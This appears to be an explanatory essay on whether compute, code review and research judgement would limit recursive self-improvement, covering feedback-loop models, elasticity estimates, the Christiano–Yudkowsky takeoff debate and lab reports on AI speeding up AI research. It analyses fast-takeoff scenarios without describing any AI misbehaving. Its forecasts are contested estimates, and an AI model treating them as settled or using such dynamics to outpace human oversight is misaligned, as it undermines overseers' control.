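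History is a weak guide to whether AI could overcome bottlenecks, because past machines were specialised. Inventors had to develop one machine for ploughing and another for weaving, whereas an AI that could learn most jobs would remove the need to start again for each task. Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, which would double the economy in under three years, mainly because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

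In a recent example of rapid automation, the share of pull requests that the software company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent in roughly a year. But generative AI is furthest advanced in programming, and people at the company still decided what to build and reviewed most of the results. The example would support the faster forecasts only if other kinds of work followed at a similar pace, including physical work, where each new machine has to be built and installed.

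## Whether bottlenecks would slow AI research done by AI

AI research is the most important test of the bottleneck argument, because progress there could remove the bottlenecks everywhere else. If improving AI takes fewer skills than running an economy, AI systems might automate AI research while they are still poor at most other work. A very large and fast workforce of these systems could then work on their remaining weaknesses, such as poor memory or judgement.

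There are good reasons to expect AI to take over AI research early. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, a program can often check the results, and AI companies know the work well and want it done faster. But a research team needs ideas, code to test them, experiments, computing power to run them, and judgement about which ideas to try and which results to believe. If one of these lags and the others cannot replace it, the bottleneck argument applies to AI research too.

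Automating AI research would not guarantee that AI gains the other skills it lacks, either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which determine what AI adds to the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to speed itself up. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at messier work, and they think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. They also describe how a narrow acceleration might spread: an AI trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to keep learning efficiently after their release, which would improve many other skills at once. The fourth premise of the bottleneck argument holds only if no such discovery is available.

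### The loop and what it needs

More capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computing power. The improved AI then helps with the next round of research. The gains from algorithms are already large. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Whether this loop speeds up by itself depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before. In the basic model that Cunningham and colleagues use, progress accelerates without any extra people or hardware if:

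*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

If algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, AI becomes *c* per cent more capable. If AI becomes 1 per cent more capable, it speeds up the discovery of new improvements by *b* per cent. A 1 per cent increase in existing discoveries also directly changes the rate of new ones by *a* per cent. In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because the easy discoveries come first.

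Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 1.6 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Now suppose AI writes code faster than people can review it, so that further gains in its ability help less and *b* falls to 1.2. The total drops to 0.9, and progress slows unless the laboratory adds people or computers. A bottleneck can therefore end the acceleration by weakening one step, even if research continues.

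The loop may also be strong for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one a hundred times more efficient without improving the other, training as a whole becomes only 1.98 times more efficient. Some improvements also have natural limits. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

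### Just below and just above one

Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, so people should see the change coming. Yudkowsky objected that a tiny improvement can turn a feedback loop that dies out into one that keeps growing. He compared AI with a nuclear pile, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, but at 1.001 it grows until something stops it.

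He is right that a smooth improvement in AI's research ability could turn a fading loop into a growing one. But near the threshold, the difference takes many generations to appear. After 100 generations, 1,000 neutrons become 905 in the first pile and 1,105 in the second. A pile gets through those generations in seconds, whereas a laboratory that takes six months to develop each model would need 50 years. If each improvement led to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next model, the growth would be obvious within a few years. Crossing the threshold matters most when the loop goes well past it or each cycle is very short.

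Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a model that includes the delay between one generation of AI and the next. He defines a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease:

reproduction number = gain to later research × share of the gain that survives development / rate at which research gets harder

When the reproduction number is above 1, small improvements grow from one cycle to the next. The growth rate rises smoothly from zero as the number passes 1, so a loop that has just become self-amplifying is hard to tell from ordinary acceleration. However fast the research is, an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year.

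The number can also fall back below 1 as research gets harder. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money or staff speed up progress without changing the number. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether a loop has become self-amplifying.

Growth can become self-sustaining across a group of laboratories before it does at any one of them. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there in the next cycle and 0.4 at the other, which copies some of the work. Together the laboratories have a reproduction number of 1.1, so growth can continue even though neither could sustain it alone.

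These results weaken Yudkowsky's objection if developing a successor takes months, but not much if an AI could rewrite and test its own software within hours. He thinks an AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in only a month, or even an hour.

Christiano replied that AI should overtake people at research when it is about as fast as they are. He thought it could do this when it still took a year to double its abilities, and saw no reason for it to happen only once doubling took ten seconds. He measured speed by the output of the whole field, which includes the effect of any bottlenecks. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster does not count as doubling the pace of research if the field still produces results at the old rate.

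In Christiano's sketch of a gradual takeoff, AI first doubles the speed of the whole field, then doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again three months later. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to a year, so an explosion could still come within a year of the first doubling, though that doubling would have served as a warning.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, limited the pace of research. Christiano answered that AI would then never double the speed of the field and his forecast would be wrong. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later changed their minds. AI would have become more capable in the meantime, so research would gain the benefits all at once.

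### Whether computing power would hold research back

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without any additional hardware. The main objection is that researchers have to run experiments to find out whether new methods work, and experiments use computing power. A million AIs doing research on the same computers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. As the easy ideas run out, they would also need more experiments for each new discovery.

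The elasticity of substitution gives this objection a number. If computing power stays fixed while the supply of AI researchers grows without limit, the pace of research can rise by at most a factor of:

*α*^(1/*ρ*)

Here *α* is the share of research costs that goes to computing power today, and *ρ* is the same function of the elasticity as before. Davidson calculates these limits in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assuming that computing power and researchers each account for half the cost. The last column applies the formula to a laboratory that spends two-thirds of its research budget on computing power.

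| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up if computing power is half of costs | Maximum if it is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Epoch AI argued that an elasticity of 0.7, which one study found for labour and capital in American manufacturing, would stop an explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson mentions other estimates ranging from about 0.45 to 0.87.

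He thinks these figures are a weak guide to AI research. They come from industries in which the balance of labour and capital varied by only about a factor of two. A software explosion would multiply the labour by thousands or more while the hardware stayed the same, and nobody has tested the formula that far from today's balance of inputs. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

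Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that AI can reduce the computing power each one needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and grow as the models do. He answers that progress in algorithms did not slow over the previous ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of computing power. That is a good answer to the claim that large experiments are essential, though the number of researchers also grew, which may have made up for the loss.

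Laboratories could also learn more from small experiments, stop bad experiments early, or improve models in ways that need few experiments. An explosion requires only one of these routes to avoid the bottleneck. Davidson suggests that very fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, so the higher long-run elasticity could apply even in a short takeoff.

Davidson's own estimate relies heavily on his intuition about how much AI research could speed up at most. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a limit below ten times today's pace implausible and a limit below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. Inferring the elasticity from a limit depends on how costs are split between researchers and computing power. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training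 models. If computing power accounts for the other two-thirds, a limit of 30 times today's pace implies an elasticity of about 0.89.

The choice between these values makes little difference at first. With ten times as much research labour, research goes 2.8 times faster at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2 times faster at an elasticity of 1. With a thousand times as much labour, the speedups are 10 and 32 times, and with 100,000 times as much, they are 20 and 316 times. Davidson concludes that computing power probably would not block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note.

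Computing power might also limit the benefit of new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points to evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, an improvement has no effect until the laboratory has a computer big enough to use it. AI systems doing research could then discover many excellent algorithms but get no benefit from them until the next data centre was built.

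### Two readings of the same four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first paper to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. It used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period while researchers' pay rose. The paper estimated the elasticity from how much more computing power per employee the companies used as its relative price fell.

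The first calculation uses the raw amount of computing power and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Computing power and researchers would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of hardware would not stop an intelligence explosion. The second uses the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would not help without more large experiments, or the reverse.

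The same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power halves, the largest models need four times as much of it, and a laboratory buys four times as much per researcher. For computing power, the elasticity is 2, because the price halved and the quantity per researcher quadrupled. For large experiments, the elasticity is zero, because each one now costs twice as much and the laboratory runs as many per researcher as before. The purchases alone cannot show whether the laboratory bought more computing power because it was cheaper or because its models had grown.

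The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they used a ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The number of large experiments each laboratory could run therefore never changes in their data, which makes the second result especially doubtful. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year suggests that experiments used about nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The definitions may differ, but a gap that large shows that outsiders know little about how laboratories divide their computing power.

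The first result is also less secure than it looks, because the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They think an explosion is implausible when the elasticity is below one, because a fixed supply of hardware eventually limits research. But if computing power is half of costs, an elasticity of 0.89 still allows research to go more than 300 times faster, which would hardly reassure anyone who fears a sudden takeoff.

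### How strong the loop is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop of AI improving AI had become self-sustaining, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled annually, and so have the inputs to research, including staff and computing power. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the index. If the other inputs stopped growing, AI could keep up this pace only if each extra point made research about 15 per cent more productive.

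Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with the productivity gains Anthropic's staff had reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Staff later estimated that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower still. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining on average over those two years.

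The average may hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight all of it, the recent figure would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gains seem to be growing, and that their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one of the estimates they list, and inputs grow at the same rate as before, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But the threshold is higher if research inputs have been growing faster than threefold a year, because each unit of research has then achieved less than the calculation assumes. Inputs may have been growing that fast, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing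 devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In a note published there, they call the calculation a very loose first draft. They list possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and computing power, but say the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The biggest unknown is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Laboratories could help by publishing what they spend on each input to research.

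The calculation also leaves out the extra income that more capable AI earns, which the company can spend on computers and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this loop, together with the spread of discoveries between fields of research, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to runaway growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. But buying chips and building data centres takes longer than editing software, so this loop is a less likely cause of a takeoff within weeks.

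### What the laboratories report

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic also found that human code review had become a new bottleneck, as it had at the software company that doubled its pull requests.

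Anthropic's own tests suggest that its models' judgement lags behind their execution. When it asked models to speed up a small training program, the best speedup rose from about 3 times to 52 times in the year to April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic also asked models what they would have done next at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong path. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At another 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

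Anthropic argues that poor judgement might not slow progress much, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be right, but it also supports the compute-bottleneck objection. If progress depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory can run, it will still have to wait for computers to run them, even if coding gets faster.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's September statement that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. That figure, like the share of code, measures who does the work rather than how fast research progresses. For pace, Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that in August the company did not believe its models had reached that threshold. In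 September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Claude was thus writing most of the code before the company reported that its pace had doubled.

All of those figures are self-reported. A newer, outside assessment came in November from METR, which had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to using AI in research, again with great uncertainty. Researchers were using Claude mainly as an assistant, and progress did not yet depend on work Claude did entirely alone.

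In informal polls, some staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Bottlenecks would produce a gap between that figure and the twofold speedup in overall progress, though staff may also overestimate their own gains. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI speeds up only the research, while progress also depends on computing power and data. For overall progress to have doubled in speed, research itself must have become much more than twice as fast.

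Suppose half of past progress came from computing power, which kept growing at its old rate, and half from better algorithms. If the overall pace of progress then doubled, and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI made algorithms improve roughly 2.6 times as fast. An elasticity of 0.5 would not allow so large a speed-up if computing power were half of research costs, so this would rule out the most severe bottleneck in the table. But if the overall pace rose to only 1.3 times its old rate, with AI causing the same share of the increase, algorithms improved about 1.5 times as fast, which that elasticity allows.

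A doubling also does not show that the loop is self-sustaining, because a useful new tool could double the pace of research once without leading to further gains. Further doublings without matching growth in staff and computers would be much stronger evidence.

The doubling itself is open to doubt. METR relied on tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports the criticism that Anthropic's progress seems to come from even faster growth in its spending on computing power. METR considered growth in computing power and concluded that it did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,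 adds that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public.

The redactions matter most for the question of what might slow AI research next. By Zvi's account, METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.
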